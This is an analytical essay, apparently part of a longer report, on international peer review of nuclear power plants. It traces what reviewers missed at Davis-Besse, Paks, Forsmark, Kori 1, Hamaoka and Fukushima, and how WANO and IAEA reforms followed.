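Running a nuclear plant well also takes tacit knowledge, which is why reviewers spend weeks on site instead of sending a checklist. Peer review needs less trust than cooperation on warheads, despite the similar complexity, because watching people run a power plant exposes fewer valuable secrets. Suppose a Chinese reviewer learns that a Korean maintenance crew sometimes skips a check. This could embarrass the company, but it wouldn't help China build a better reactor or weapon. Some of what a reviewer might learn is more sensitive. For example,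 an attacker could use information about which of the plant's alarms don't work.

Design lies somewhere in between. Companies that sell reactors compete, and design details can be worth a lot of money. Kovynev wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that WANO does not advise on design questions. The EUR Association, through which European electricity companies try to influence the design of future reactors, suspended the Russian operator Rosenergoatom over the war in Ukraine (EUR Association), while WANO kept Russian plants as members. This fits the idea that cooperation on running plants is more durable than cooperation on design, but the two bodies also had different things to lose. Europeans could plan new reactors without Russian advice, but they would still be exposed to an accident at an existing Russian plant.

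Some hosts show outsiders their designs. IAEA teams examined the design of the old Soviet reactors in 1991, when their owners needed help. The IAEA calendar also lists a technical review of the safety analysis for the Russian-designed Rooppur plant in Bangladesh. Experts can do much of this work from documents, and a customer has good reason to want the seller's calculations checked. So secrecy is only part of the reason peer reviews mostly leave design out. They also leave it out because the reviewers are operators and a few weeks on site is too short to check a reactor's design.

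China has invited outside review even of its nuclear security. In 2017 it hosted its first IAEA mission on the subject, which examined how the Fangjiashan plant at Qinshan protected its nuclear material. China Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog conducts first security advisory mission in China* reports, citing the Chinese government, that the team's final report was favourable. The team's leader came from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Electricity Forum's *International Atomic Energy Agency agency commends China's nuclear security*.

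This kind of openness has been harder to maintain between the two governments. By July 2026 strategic competition had derailed official American engagement with China on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that was keeping unofficial talks going. Reviews of operation and regulation fared better. Americans helped to review China's regulator in 2025, and that November they joined Chinese experts in reviewing Shin Kori 2. Besides the difference in subject, one reason may be that the IAEA organised both reviews, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to ask the other for anything.

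## Accident investigations: near misses at plants that had been reviewed

Reviewers with access to a plant can still miss its most serious hazard. After an accident or a near miss, investigators usually go through years of records and question the staff, so their reports are the best public evidence of what earlier reviewers missed. Six cases that came to light between 2002 and 2026 suggest three main reasons reviewers miss a hazard: it lay outside what reviews cover, people saw signs of it but underestimated them, or the host concealed it.

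| Case | Hazard | How it came to light | Main reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, United States, 2002 | Acid ate a hole in the steel lid of the reactor | A nozzle tipped over during a repair | Underrated |
| Tokyo Electric, Japan, 2002 | Inspection records left out cracks in reactor parts | A contractor's engineer told the government | Concealed |
| Paks, Hungary, 2003 | Fuel overheated in a cleaning tank | A radiation alarm | Outside the scope |
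| Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 | Backup power supplies shared a weakness | A short circuit outside the plant | Outside the scope |
| Kori 1, South Korea, 2012 | The plant lost all power for its cooling pumps | A city councillor overheard a conversation | Concealed |
| Hamaoka, Japan, 2026 | The owner hand-picked earthquake data | A whistleblower told the regulator | Concealed |

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

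The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) was running Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant in Ohio, when workers found the hole in March 2002. The NRC judged that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island (Lochbaum 2016, *Rapid Regulator Response*).

The fullest account is the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, which the agency commissioned to find out why nobody had prevented the damage. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Nickel-alloy nozzles pass through the reactor's lid and can slowly crack. When water escapes through a crack, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid crystals do little harm to steel, but tests had shown that wet acid could eat away about four inches of it a year, even when the leak was too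 small for the plant's instruments to measure.

The lid was 6.63 inches thick, so at that rate the acid could eat through it in about 20 months. Davis-Besse refuelled about every two years, and INPO evaluated American plants about as often, so in theory a lid could be sound at one evaluation and have a hole in it by the next. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was probably slower, since the warning signs went back to at least 1996.

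Workers found the hole by luck, when a nozzle they had just repaired tipped sideways as they withdrew their machine. The cavity beside it covered 20 to 30 square inches and went right through the carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure water, and it had not been designed to do that. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water.

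### What the plant's staff knew

The staff inspected the lid with a video camera during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000. They had to push the camera through small drainage holes, and an engineer estimated in 1996 that they could examine only 50 to 60 percent of the surface. That year they saw a light dusting of acid, with some rust-coloured deposits. By 2000 the people watching the video were describing "mountains" of acid, and the camera got stuck. The deposits had turned red and brown, a sign that the acid was dissolving steel.

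Boric acid left other clues elsewhere in the reactor building. It fouled the air coolers, which needed repeated cleaning. In 1999 particles of rust and acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters so quickly that staff planned to change them every other day. Acid had also corroded the nuts on an important valve in 1998, dissolving one completely. A Davis-Besse engineer explained the lessons of that episode at an industry workshop in May 2001.

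Some people at the plant knew what red acid meant but didn't apply the lesson to the lid. Many assumed the lid was hot enough to keep the acid dry and harmless. After a nozzle leaked at a French reactor in 1991, American plant owners studied the danger and concluded in 1993 that inspections would find any leak long before the lid became unsafe. The NRC agreed. But this conclusion depended on plants cleaning and inspecting their lids properly, and several Davis-Besse engineers had never read the study or didn't remember its contents.

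Shortages of money and time made matters worse. After inflation, the plant's engineering budget fell by almost 60 percent between 1991 and 2001, and the number of engineering staff fell from 218 to 123. In 1990, engineers proposed cutting larger openings to make the lid easier to inspect. Managers cancelled the project, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times. During the shutdown in 2000, workers took away the cleaning equipment after one day without asking the engineer in charge, and the plant restarted with acid still on the lid.

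FENOC's own investigators reached similar conclusions in *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). They blamed a focus on production combined with doing the minimum that the regulator required. Staff had come to assume that a problem was not serious unless someone proved it was. Bonuses at senior levels rewarded production more than safety. The investigators also concluded that following the plant's existing procedures would have prevented the serious damage, so a gap in technical knowledge was not solely to blame.

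### What outsiders saw and underrated

Several people whose job was to check the plant had a chance to catch the problem. The NRC's senior resident inspector knew in 2000 that there was acid on the lid, but did not think it was significant and did not tell a supervisor. The company's quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid that year. They relied on paperwork and did not look at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes.

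The NRC task force also found that "third-party reviews" had noted the plant's long history of leaks and the damaged valve, but had not connected these signs. The task force did not name the reviewers, but INPO may well have been one of them, since its teams had probably visited several times while the signs accumulated.

INPO's evaluations of the plant are confidential, but some indirect evidence is public. After Public Citizen published its comparison of secret INPO reports with NRC ones, the NRC looked again at Davis-Besse and concluded in 1994 that its own overall assessment and INPO's were "in substantial agreement". This was before most of the known warning signs, so it doesn't show what INPO thought in 2000. But it shows that the advice McGaffigan had heard, to believe whichever body gave the worse rating, is no help if both think well of a plant.

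The best evidence about INPO's performance comes from its own internal review after the discovery. INPO's president, Alfred Tollison, described a key finding in a letter to the NRC's chairman that accompanied *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). He wrote that INPO needed to get better at recognising safety culture problems, including excessive pressure to produce electricity, and to address them "more openly". The call for openness is awkward for defenders of confidential reviews, because INPO thought it had not been open enough even though its reports were already confidential.

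A reviewer could probably have found the hazard by reading the reports on the lid, watching the videotapes and asking where the rust in the filters was coming from. Peer reviewers usually visit while a plant is running, when nobody can get near the lid to inspect it. WANO teams ask "so what?" about each observation, which should help in a case like this, because clogged filters seem like a minor problem until somebody works out that the rust must come from corroding steel. A reviewer who knew about the tests on wet acid would also have helped. The NRC had the results, but few of its staff knew about them.

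Davis-Besse's good reputation also protected it from hard questions. The NRC's regional office saw the plant as a good performer, according to the task force's working notes, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002). The task force later heard that regional meetings discussed such plants much less than the ones already in trouble. Lochbaum notes that on the day in April 2002 when the NRC reported on the corrosion, it also announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top performers. WANO's plan to give more help to the plants that need it most carries a similar risk, because WANO could misjudge which plants those are.

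Performance indicators were not much help. In 1999 the Davis-Besse reactor was losing up to 0.8 gallons of water a minute from unidentified sources, which was high but below the legal limit of one gallon. At a June 2003 workshop, recorded in NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Safety Culture Workshop* (2003), the safety consultant Thomas Murley warned that the usual indicators turn downwards only when a plant is already well into its decline. The earlier signs he listed included leaking valves, superficial explanations of odd equipment behaviour and decisions dominated by production, all of which applied to Davis-Besse. Visitors who spend two weeks in the field are well placed to notice these signs, so the case supports peer review, though it also shows faults in how reviewers did it.

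Concealment also played some part. In 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FENOC wanted to wait until its refuelling the following spring. The agency began drafting an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. According to the working notes, after NRC staff saw videos of the lid, three voted to shut the reactor down and at least ten voted to let it run. The notes also record that FENOC's written answers contained a lot of inaccurate information, and that the resident inspector was the only person at the agency who heard about the red-brown deposits before the discovery. In 2006, FENOC agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC.

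### INPO's response

INPO issued a preliminary version of its safety-culture principles in November 2003 and the final version a year later. An NRC comparison lists all eight. For example, leaders should demonstrate commitment to safety, decisions should put safety first, and staff should cultivate a questioning attitude. Few managers would disagree with any of this, and FENOC's probably wouldn't have in 2000. The principles are useful mainly because they give evaluators a recognised basis for criticising a plant's priorities. Before that, a manager could more easily dismiss such criticism as opinion.

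Tollison also sent the NRC a list of what plants had done with the preliminary version. One company's chief nuclear officer compared its culture with the principles, discussed the results with the managers of each plant and briefed the board. Another plant surveyed about 150 employees. Others printed the principles on cards or added them to managers' annual appraisals. The list shows that the industry took the document seriously, but not that any plant became safer.

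The NRC also wanted outsiders to keep checking Davis-Besse itself. After the plant restarted in 2004, third parties carried out 20 assessments, which the NRC reviewed. Unlike ordinary peer reviews, these assessments carried the regulator's authority. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that FENOC had dealt with the organisational problems behind the damage.

Two months after the discovery, Zack Pate told the NRC that one of the industry's greatest challenges was to stop economic pressure from weakening its focus on safety, and added, "I think we are handling it well."

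### Paks and Forsmark: hazards outside the review

Paks, the Hungarian plant that hosted WANO's first peer review, had an accident outside the reactor on 10 April 2003. Deposits had built up on the fuel of unit 2 and were obstructing the flow of cooling water. The plant hired the French-German company Framatome ANP to clean the fuel in a tank at the bottom of a deep pool beside the reactor. A smaller tank had worked well a few years earlier, but the new one held 30 fuel assemblies, several times as many.

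Used fuel gives off heat long after it leaves a reactor. During cleaning, a powerful pump kept enough water moving through the tank to cool the fuel. When the cleaning finished that afternoon, the crane was not ready to remove the fuel, so the contractor's staff left it in the closed tank with a much smaller pump running. Much of the water left the tank without passing up through the fuel. The water around the fuel boiled, steam collected under the lid, and the upper parts of the fuel were dry for hours. A radioactive gas alarm went off late that evening. When workers unlocked the lid early the next morning, cold water rushed in and shattered the overheated fuel.

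Few people outside the plant received any significant radiation, but most of the 30 assemblies broke. An IAEA team examined the accident that June and criticised both the plant and the Hungarian regulator for relying too heavily on the contractor. Both had assessed an unproven design with too little rigour, partly because they were short of time and partly because the smaller tank had given them confidence.

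The last OSART mission had been in 2001, before the new tank was in use, so its reviewers could not have noticed the flaw. Even a team that arrived the week before the accident would probably have needed an engineer to calculate how the water would flow to find it, and OSART teams don't normally check designs. Reviewers would have done better to examine how the plant supervised its contractors and tested new equipment. A team that found those arrangements weak might have prevented the accident without knowing anything about the tank.

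Forsmark is an even clearer example of a design problem. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard outside the Swedish plant sent a voltage surge into unit 1. The reactor had four parallel sets of backup power equipment, intended to prevent one fault from disabling them all. But the surge knocked out the battery-backed supplies in two of the four sets, and the diesel generators in those two sets failed to connect automatically. The remaining two sets kept the reactor cool, and operators connected the failed sets' generators by hand after about 20 minutes.

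The four sets had the same design, so the surge could conceivably have disabled all of them. Finding this weakness in advance would have required studying how each device responded to a sudden change in voltage. WANO's reviewers, who examined the design basis only minimally, would almost certainly not have done that. An OSART team came to Forsmark in 2008, when the problem was already well known.

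### When the host hides the facts

In August 2002 Japan's regulator announced that Tokyo Electric Power Company had falsified inspection records during the 1980s and 1990s. The company had, for example, failed to report cracks in the shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the reactor cores. An engineer who had inspected the reactors for General Electric had told the Japanese government about the falsification two years earlier. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

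An OSART team had reviewed one of the company's plants, Fukushima Daini, in 1992. Peer reviewers read many records, but they can't tell a record that omits a crack from the record of a part without one. The team could have discovered the deception by inspecting the shrouds again, which would have required special equipment and a shutdown, or by meeting someone willing to tell them about it. The engineer who eventually disclosed it worked for a contractor, and reviewers spend most of their time with the plant's own employees.

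Three months before the announcement, Pate had told the NRC that WANO's members had "a high sense of integrity" about the performance indicators they reported. The Japanese records were not WANO indicators, so the scandal did not prove Pate wrong. But it showed that a large and respected member could falsify safety records for years, which makes trust in members' integrity a weaker safeguard than it had seemed. The same company ran Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011.

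The Kori 1 reactor stands on the site that hosted the first OSART mission in 1983. On the evening of 9 February 2012, while the reactor was shut down for refuelling, a worker testing electrical equipment accidentally cut off the reactor's outside power. One emergency diesel generator was out of service for maintenance and the other failed to start. For 12 minutes the plant had no power for the pumps that cooled its fuel. The cooling water heated up but did not boil, and nobody was hurt.

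The plant's managers decided not to report the blackout. They kept it secret for over a month, until a Busan city councillor who had overheard people discussing it in a restaurant began asking questions. An IAEA team visited in June at the government's request, so it already knew about the blackout when it arrived.

A review during that month might have caught the managers. Plant computers record temperatures and voltages automatically, and a reviewer who compared them with the control-room log could have noticed the discrepancy. Many of the staff must also have known. But reviewers have little reason to check a log against the computers unless they suspect the host of lying, and both WANO and the IAEA ask them to behave as colleagues. Reviewers could reduce this weakness by comparing the log with the computer data for a few recent dates chosen at random, which would take very little of an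 honest plant's time.

The most recent case is at Hamaoka, a Japanese plant that has been idle since 2011. To get the regulator's approval to restart it, its owner, Chubu Electric Power, had to show how strongly an earthquake might shake the site, which companies do by simulating many possible earthquakes. Chubu had told the regulator that it calculated 20 versions of the ground motion and used the one closest to the average. In January 2026 it admitted that staff might have produced many sets of results and picked the one they wanted. The regulator, which had started asking questions after a whistleblower contacted it in 2025, suspended its assessment of the plant.

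Hamaoka's OSART mission was in 1995, decades too early to catch the problem. A newer one would probably not have helped either, since earthquake calculations belong to the design basis, which OSART missions don't review. The case also shows that a host can fool its regulator, not just invited reviewers. The regulator had legal powers and years to examine the application, but it still needed a tip to discover the deception.

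All three deceptions came to light because someone disclosed them, not because a reviewer spotted a false record. A plant or company that wants to catch concealment therefore needs a safe way for employees and contractors to report it. Reviewers can test whether that system works. It apparently didn't at Davis-Besse, where the task force learned that the plant's ombudsman had not handled a concern about the incomplete cleaning of the lid under the normal procedure.

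### The danger of hindsight

The warning signs at Davis-Besse were much harder to spot at the time than they are in hindsight. A plant like it writes thousands of problem reports a year. NRC inspectors who came in 2001 chose which to examine from a list of short summaries, and the summary of the crucial one mentioned only that acid had leaked from the drainage holes. The full report included photographs and described red-brown acid and about 15 gallons of deposits. The inspectors passed over it, and a peer review team with two weeks on site might easily have done the same. The NRC task force acknowledged that nobody could read every report in full during such an inspection.

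Accident inquiries also give a biased picture of how often reviews fail. Suppose 100 plants each have a hidden hazard, and reviewers find 90 of them in time. The other ten plants have accidents. Investigators study those ten and discover that the reviewers missed the hazard every time, even though they caught 90 percent of the hazards overall. If the reviewers had caught only ten, there would have been 90 inquiries instead of ten, but each would have looked much the same.

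Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, write that the nuclear industry tends to study its failures and neglect its successes. They also found that plants more often adopted lessons that improved efficiency than lessons that required immediate spending to prevent an uncertain disaster. If so, the hazards that remain after repeated reviews may tend to be the ones that are expensive to fix, and operators can know about such a hazard for years without fixing it. The access openings at Davis-Besse fit this pattern.

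Comparing a plant that had an accident with similar plants that did not can reduce the bias. Babcock & Wilcox had designed Davis-Besse and several other American reactors, all with vulnerable nozzles. By the end of November 2001, the owners of all the others had inspected their nozzles and found cracks. INPO evaluated those plants too, so plants under its review could catch the problem in time as well as miss it. The owners and the NRC, which had asked for the inspections, deserve most of the credit for them. But the comparison suggests that the decisive difference was how Davis-Besse's managers responded to a danger that the whole industry had heard about.

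## Accident investigations: Fukushima and the reforms that followed

Davis-Besse's managers neglected a danger that the owners of similar plants had already checked for. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a less certain warning about Fukushima Daiichi, its six-reactor plant on Japan's north-east coast. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could flood the site. A tsunami flooded it in 2011, more than two decades after foreign reviewers first visited a Japanese plant.

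### How the tsunami disabled the plant

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake damaged the power lines supplying the site, according to NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015). Three of the six reactors were running, and they shut down automatically. The fuel still gave off heat, so the plant needed power for its cooling pumps. Its emergency diesel generators started as intended.

The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. Solar Daily's *UN atomic agency approves safety plan* gives its height as 14 metres. The seawater pumps used for cooling stood only about 4 metres above the local reference level, and the main buildings of units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. The earthquake had also lowered the ground by about 0.66 metres, according to the IAEA's 2015 study *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

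Seawater flooded the pumps, almost all the generators and much of the switchgear (the equipment that distributes power around the plant). A reactor that lost power could normally draw it from a neighbouring unit, but units 1 to 4 lost power together. The plant's batteries could last only four to six hours, and the water disabled some of them. Operators could not keep the fuel cool, and the three reactors that had been running melted down. About 80,000 people had to leave their homes.

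### TEPCO's own tsunami estimates

The government first licensed the plant in 1966 on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres. In 2002, TEPCO raised this figure to 5.7 metres after simulating 145 tsunamis with a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had just published. But the method specified which earthquakes to simulate, mostly from historical records. Nobody had recorded a great earthquake in the ocean trench directly off Fukushima, so TEPCO's simulations left out that part of the trench.

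A government research body thought that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO modelled the effect of one off Fukushima, using the source of an 1896 tsunami that had struck further north. In the model, the water reached 15.7 metres at one end of the site, where the ground stood at 10 metres. TEPCO also modelled the tsunami of 869, which had left deposits in the soil along the coast.

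| Year of estimate | Earthquake assumed | Highest water level at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Original permit | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Great earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2008–2009 | Repeat of the 869 earthquake | 9.2 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer data on the seabed and tides | 6.1 m |

TEPCO acted on the estimates from the standard method by raising equipment for its seawater pumps, though the IAEA could not establish exactly what the company had raised. TEPCO took no interim precautions based on the higher estimates. In 2009 it asked the civil engineers to review the earthquakes that companies should assume, and in August 2010, seven months before the accident, it set up an internal working group on tsunamis.

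Some of TEPCO's reasons for waiting were reasonable. A government disaster council had considered the trench earthquake in 2007 and decided not to plan for it. Other companies used the same standard method, and Japanese scientists did not think an earthquake above magnitude 9 was credible there. But the lack of a historical record was a weak argument, because the time between great earthquakes can be longer than the period the records cover. TEPCO also wanted more research on the 869 tsunami, although a repeat of it would have flooded the seawater pumps even if it had not reached the main buildings.

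Plant owners could add partial protection before scientists agreed. In 2007 the owner of Tokai Daini, a plant further down the coast, recalculated the plant's estimated tsunami height using a local government's assumptions. The estimate rose by less than a metre, to 5.7 metres, and the company decided to build a seven-metre wall to protect the plant's pumps. TEPCO itself had made buildings watertight at Fukushima Daini, its other plant in the area, after the 2002 estimate.

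Blandford and May object to calling the tsunami a once-in-a-thousand-years event. A flood with a one in 1,000 chance each year has about a 4% chance of striking a particular plant during 40 years of operation. If 200 plants each faced that risk, about eight would be hit in that time. Blandford and May note that people had used the same phrase about a 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France, which released no radioactivity but could have served as a warning.

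### The reviews that Japan had hosted

Fukushima Daiichi never hosted an OSART mission. TEPCO's *IAEA OSART Follow-up Mission Overview* lists five missions to Japanese plants before the accident: Takahama in 1988, Fukushima Daini in 1992, Hamaoka in 1995, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2004 and Mihama in 2009. Fukushima Daini is about ten kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, but its mission took place 16 years before TEPCO calculated the 15.7-metre wave.

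The 2004 mission went to TEPCO's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the opposite coast. According to the IAEA, the team's experts came from eight countries and had more than 400 person-years of nuclear power experience. Three years later an earthquake shook the plant harder than its designers had allowed for. The reactors shut down safely, and the IAEA set up a centre for seismic safety the following year. By then both TEPCO and the agency had seen that a natural hazard could exceed a Japanese plant's design basis.

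WANO must have reviewed Fukushima Daiichi at least once, since it had covered every commercial plant by February 2010. Its findings there are private, but they are very unlikely to have included tsunami height, because WANO's reviews did not cover it. Zack Pate told the NRC in 2002 that WANO took only a minimal look at the design basis and that there should be more in future. But WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 that, after the accident, a commission set up by WANO still identified the design basis, and events beyond it, as a gap in the association's scope.

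INPO (2012) described TEPCO's two Fukushima plants as being in good condition on the day of the accident, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised workspaces. Reviewers treat such conditions as evidence that a plant is well run, and might well have been impressed had they arrived that morning, but the conditions had almost no bearing on whether the site would flood.

### Why the regulator did not fill the gap

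Operators could more safely leave the design basis out of their reviews if the regulator checked it, but Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), mostly did not. Japanese plants' periodic safety reviews did not reconsider the design or outside hazards such as floods, although the IAEA's guidance recommended that they should. NISA also had no legal power to order improvements in anything that a plant's original permit covered. In 2006 it asked companies to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards voluntarily, and TEPCO had not finished when the tsunami struck.

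Other governments could have learned this from Japan's own 2010 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which stated that the periodic review "does not cover the design review" and explained that Japanese plants already had sufficient safety margins.

Of the known reviews, the IAEA's 2007 mission to the Japanese regulator, NISA, probably came closest to the problem. The reviewers learned that inspectors could visit plants only at certain times, and that NISA's role overlapped confusingly with another safety body's. They suggested that periodic reviews assess each plant's safety comprehensively and that companies send NISA the conclusions. If Japan had followed this advice thoroughly, someone at NISA might have asked about tsunamis, but it was only a suggestion. In 2015 the IAEA still concluded, partly from that mission, that Japan had had the organisations and systems needed to meet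 IAEA standards, and it attributed the weaknesses to how these worked in practice.

### What the inquiries concluded

The inquiry by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. It described the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, as "cozy". NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its staff changed jobs every two or three years, so they often depended on the expertise of the companies they regulated.

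A separate, private inquiry criticised the division of responsibility between the state and the companies. According to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), which followed up that inquiry's work, the system let companies excuse themselves by saying they had kept to the government's standards. Bill Lee had warned after Three Mile Island that compliance did not guarantee safety. Peer reviews are supposed to look beyond compliance, but the reviewers also took the official tsunami height as given.

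World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015) reports that the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, blamed the accident partly on a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were safe. The agency's study found that the company, the regulator (NISA) and the public had reinforced this belief in one another. NISA opposed some new precautions partly because it had already told citizens that a major accident would not happen.

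The IAEA also found that nobody had sufficiently evaluated the safety culture of the Japanese organisations before the accident. This finding is uncomfortable for peer reviewers, who are meant to be good at judging safety culture. The agency added that the problem was not unique to Japan. It had conducted several of the reviews in question itself, so it had a reason to be tactful about them.

So the narrow scope of the reviews only partly excuses them. Reviewers on a two-week visit could not have settled whether the 15.7-metre estimate was right, but they could have asked what alarming results the company had recently obtained and how it had responded. They could also have asked operators to talk through a 12-hour loss of all power. The batteries would have run out after four to six hours, and the staff expected core damage if the power had not returned by then. Japan's nuclear safety commission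 had considered this danger with the companies' help and decided that Japanese power supplies were too reliable for it to matter.

### WANO's reforms

WANO responded quickly to Fukushima. Its commission reported in September 2011, and WANO's members unanimously supported the recommendations at a meeting in Shenzhen the next month. WANO turned the recommendations into 12 projects. By 2015 it said it had made enough progress to close ten and was carrying out the other two.

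Plants now have a review every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up visit after two. A review by another organisation can count if WANO judges it equivalent to its own. Reviewers also examine emergency preparedness, plans for severe accidents and the pools that store used fuel, according to WANO's account in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

Reviews of company headquarters may be the most relevant reform, because senior managers decide whether to spend money in response to a doubtful tsunami estimate. A team that visits only the plant might never meet them. WANO now requires a headquarters review every six years, and it said in 2018 that every member had hosted at least one.

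WANO's numerical ratings, once optional, are now part of every plant's review. The chief executive receives a score that compares the plant with others worldwide, which brings WANO closer to the system that embarrassed American executives. But the ratings are confidential, and they can only reflect what reviewers examine, so a tidy, well-run plant with a low sea wall could still get a good rating.

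WANO's reforms to its coverage of design are limited. Reviewers now check whether a plant properly manages the design features that its safety depends on. But WANO explained in Nuclear Plant Journal that it "does not make design-change recommendations or evaluate the design of the plant itself".

If WANO had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi in this way in 2010, the team might have checked that TEPCO had raised the right pumps for a 6.1-metre tsunami, kept watertight doors in working order and trained staff for a flood. Those checks would have been useful, but they would not have tested whether 6.1 metres was the right height to plan for. The team might still have come across the 15.7-metre calculation while reading about the site, and a good reviewer would have asked why nobody had acted on it. In 2016, Prozesky claimed only that WANO would have "a better chance now" of noticing such a problem.

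### How compulsory reviews became voluntary

Amano tried to give the IAEA more power to choose which plants it reviewed. In a speech to ministers in Vienna in June 2011, he proposed that the agency select plants at random and review about one in ten over three years. Governments would consent in advance to a review of any of their plants, so no treaty would need to be amended. All member states would see the reports, and follow-up missions would check that hosts had carried out the recommendations.

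Governments would still have had to consent to these reviews, but they would have done so before knowing which plant the IAEA would pick. A government could no longer have offered its best plant and kept reviewers away from its worst. Amano also expected operators to take more care if they knew a team might come. This pressure would have been fairly mild, since a plant with a one in ten chance of selection every three years has about a 27% chance of a visit in nine years.

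Some people at the conference wanted to go further. The chairpersons' summaries, published by Japan's foreign ministry, record suggestions to make the IAEA's reviews of plants and regulators mandatory for every country with nuclear power, publish the results, and start with older plants. Fukushima Daiichi, which dated from the early 1970s, would have been among the first plants reviewed.

Governments weakened the proposals over the summer. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compared successive drafts of what became the IAEA's Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. The agency first dropped random selection and the 10% target. Under the next draft, countries would "commit" to inviting reviews periodically. By 29 August, the IAEA would only strongly encourage them to host reviews voluntarily. The drafters also removed a sentence calling the proposals a significant step forward. One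 Western diplomat said that as memories of Fukushima faded, people were becoming less willing to act.

The United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed compulsory outside inspections, arguing, as many governments had before Chernobyl, that safety was the responsibility of national authorities. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* quotes the American energy secretary, Steven Chu, who wanted to keep "the central role of national regulators and plant operators". Russia also supported the voluntary version, according to Kimball's *'Too weak'* (2011). Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved* reports that diplomats mostly blamed American pressure for the changes, though some also named China.

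The IAEA's members approved the final plan by consensus in September 2011, but France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Denmark and Singapore were disappointed with it. Switzerland called it "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had wanted in June, while Amano defended it as a significant step forward. France had the most reactors of the six disappointed countries and exported them, so not every country with a large nuclear industry opposed stronger reviews. Britain also supported Amano's proposal to expand reviews, according to CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*.

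Chu's argument was reasonable for the United States. The NRC and INPO already examined American plants closely, so an occasional foreign team would have added little. Compulsory foreign reviews might also have made it less clear who was responsible for safety. The argument was much weaker for countries like Japan, where the regulator lacked independence and the power to order improvements. The United States hardly needed a common rule, but its resistance made it easier for countries with weaker regulators to avoid one.

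But compulsory reviews alone would probably not have prevented Fukushima, because reviewers had missed the tsunami risk mainly by not looking for it. Amano wanted the IAEA's teams to review operation, emergency preparedness and regulators. Countries would first assess earthquake and flood risks themselves, and the IAEA would then review their assessments. Governments argued mainly about whether plants had to accept reviewers.

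### Which promises were kept

WANO says it has kept most of its promises. Prozesky said in 2016 that every plant had been reviewed within the required time, and WANO still describes the post-2011 cycle on its website. Although outsiders can't check the quality of these reviews, they can see that WANO has continued the more frequent reviews long after the political pressure of 2011 subsided.

The IAEA's record is weaker. The plan asked each country with nuclear power plants to host an OSART mission within three years. There were about 29 such countries, so this would have taken nearly ten missions a year, but the agency's totals average fewer than five a year between 2013 and 2021. Amano's abandoned target would have required about seven a year to cover the world's roughly 200 nuclear stations. The voluntary plan therefore produced fewer reviews than the proposal it replaced would have required,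 and governments could still choose the plants and object to publication.

Peer review made some progress. India, which had opposed making reviews compulsory, hosted its first OSART mission in 2012. The UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report Aug 2013* (2013) states that Britain was supplying experts for about four reviews of foreign regulators each year. It also mentions a European pool of experts for such reviews. A 2009 directive had already made these reviews compulsory for members of the European Union. States that refused an obligation at the IAEA might therefore accept one within a smaller group that already shares laws and courts.

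### Whether reviewers now question the hazard

TEPCO hosted another OSART mission in 2015, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. According to the IAEA, it lasted 14 days and covered management, training, operations, radiation protection, technical support, the use of lessons from past events, emergency preparedness and severe accidents. The last two subjects are relevant to Fukushima, but none of the eight is the design basis, so the team could have finished without asking how high a tsunami might be.

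The mission produced six recommendations and nine suggestions. When a team returned in 2017, it found that TEPCO had resolved eight of the 15 and made satisfactory progress on the rest. TEPCO's two examples of resolved findings are that operators needed clearer written guidance and that workers needed better checks for contamination. OSART teams had been asking for sensible improvements like these since the 1980s. The findings at Shin Kori 2 in 2026 were similar.

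Some reviewers do question outside hazards, but mostly in other programmes. In 2011 and 2012 European regulators had operators reassess whether their plants could survive earthquakes, floods and long power cuts, and then examined one another's results. The IAEA also reviews how sites are designed against particular hazards, but only if a government requests this separately. In January 2012 it sent a team to examine how Japan was reassessing its plants, and found NISA's instructions and review process generally consistent with IAEA standards. That finding covered the method and did not establish whether each sea wall was high enough.

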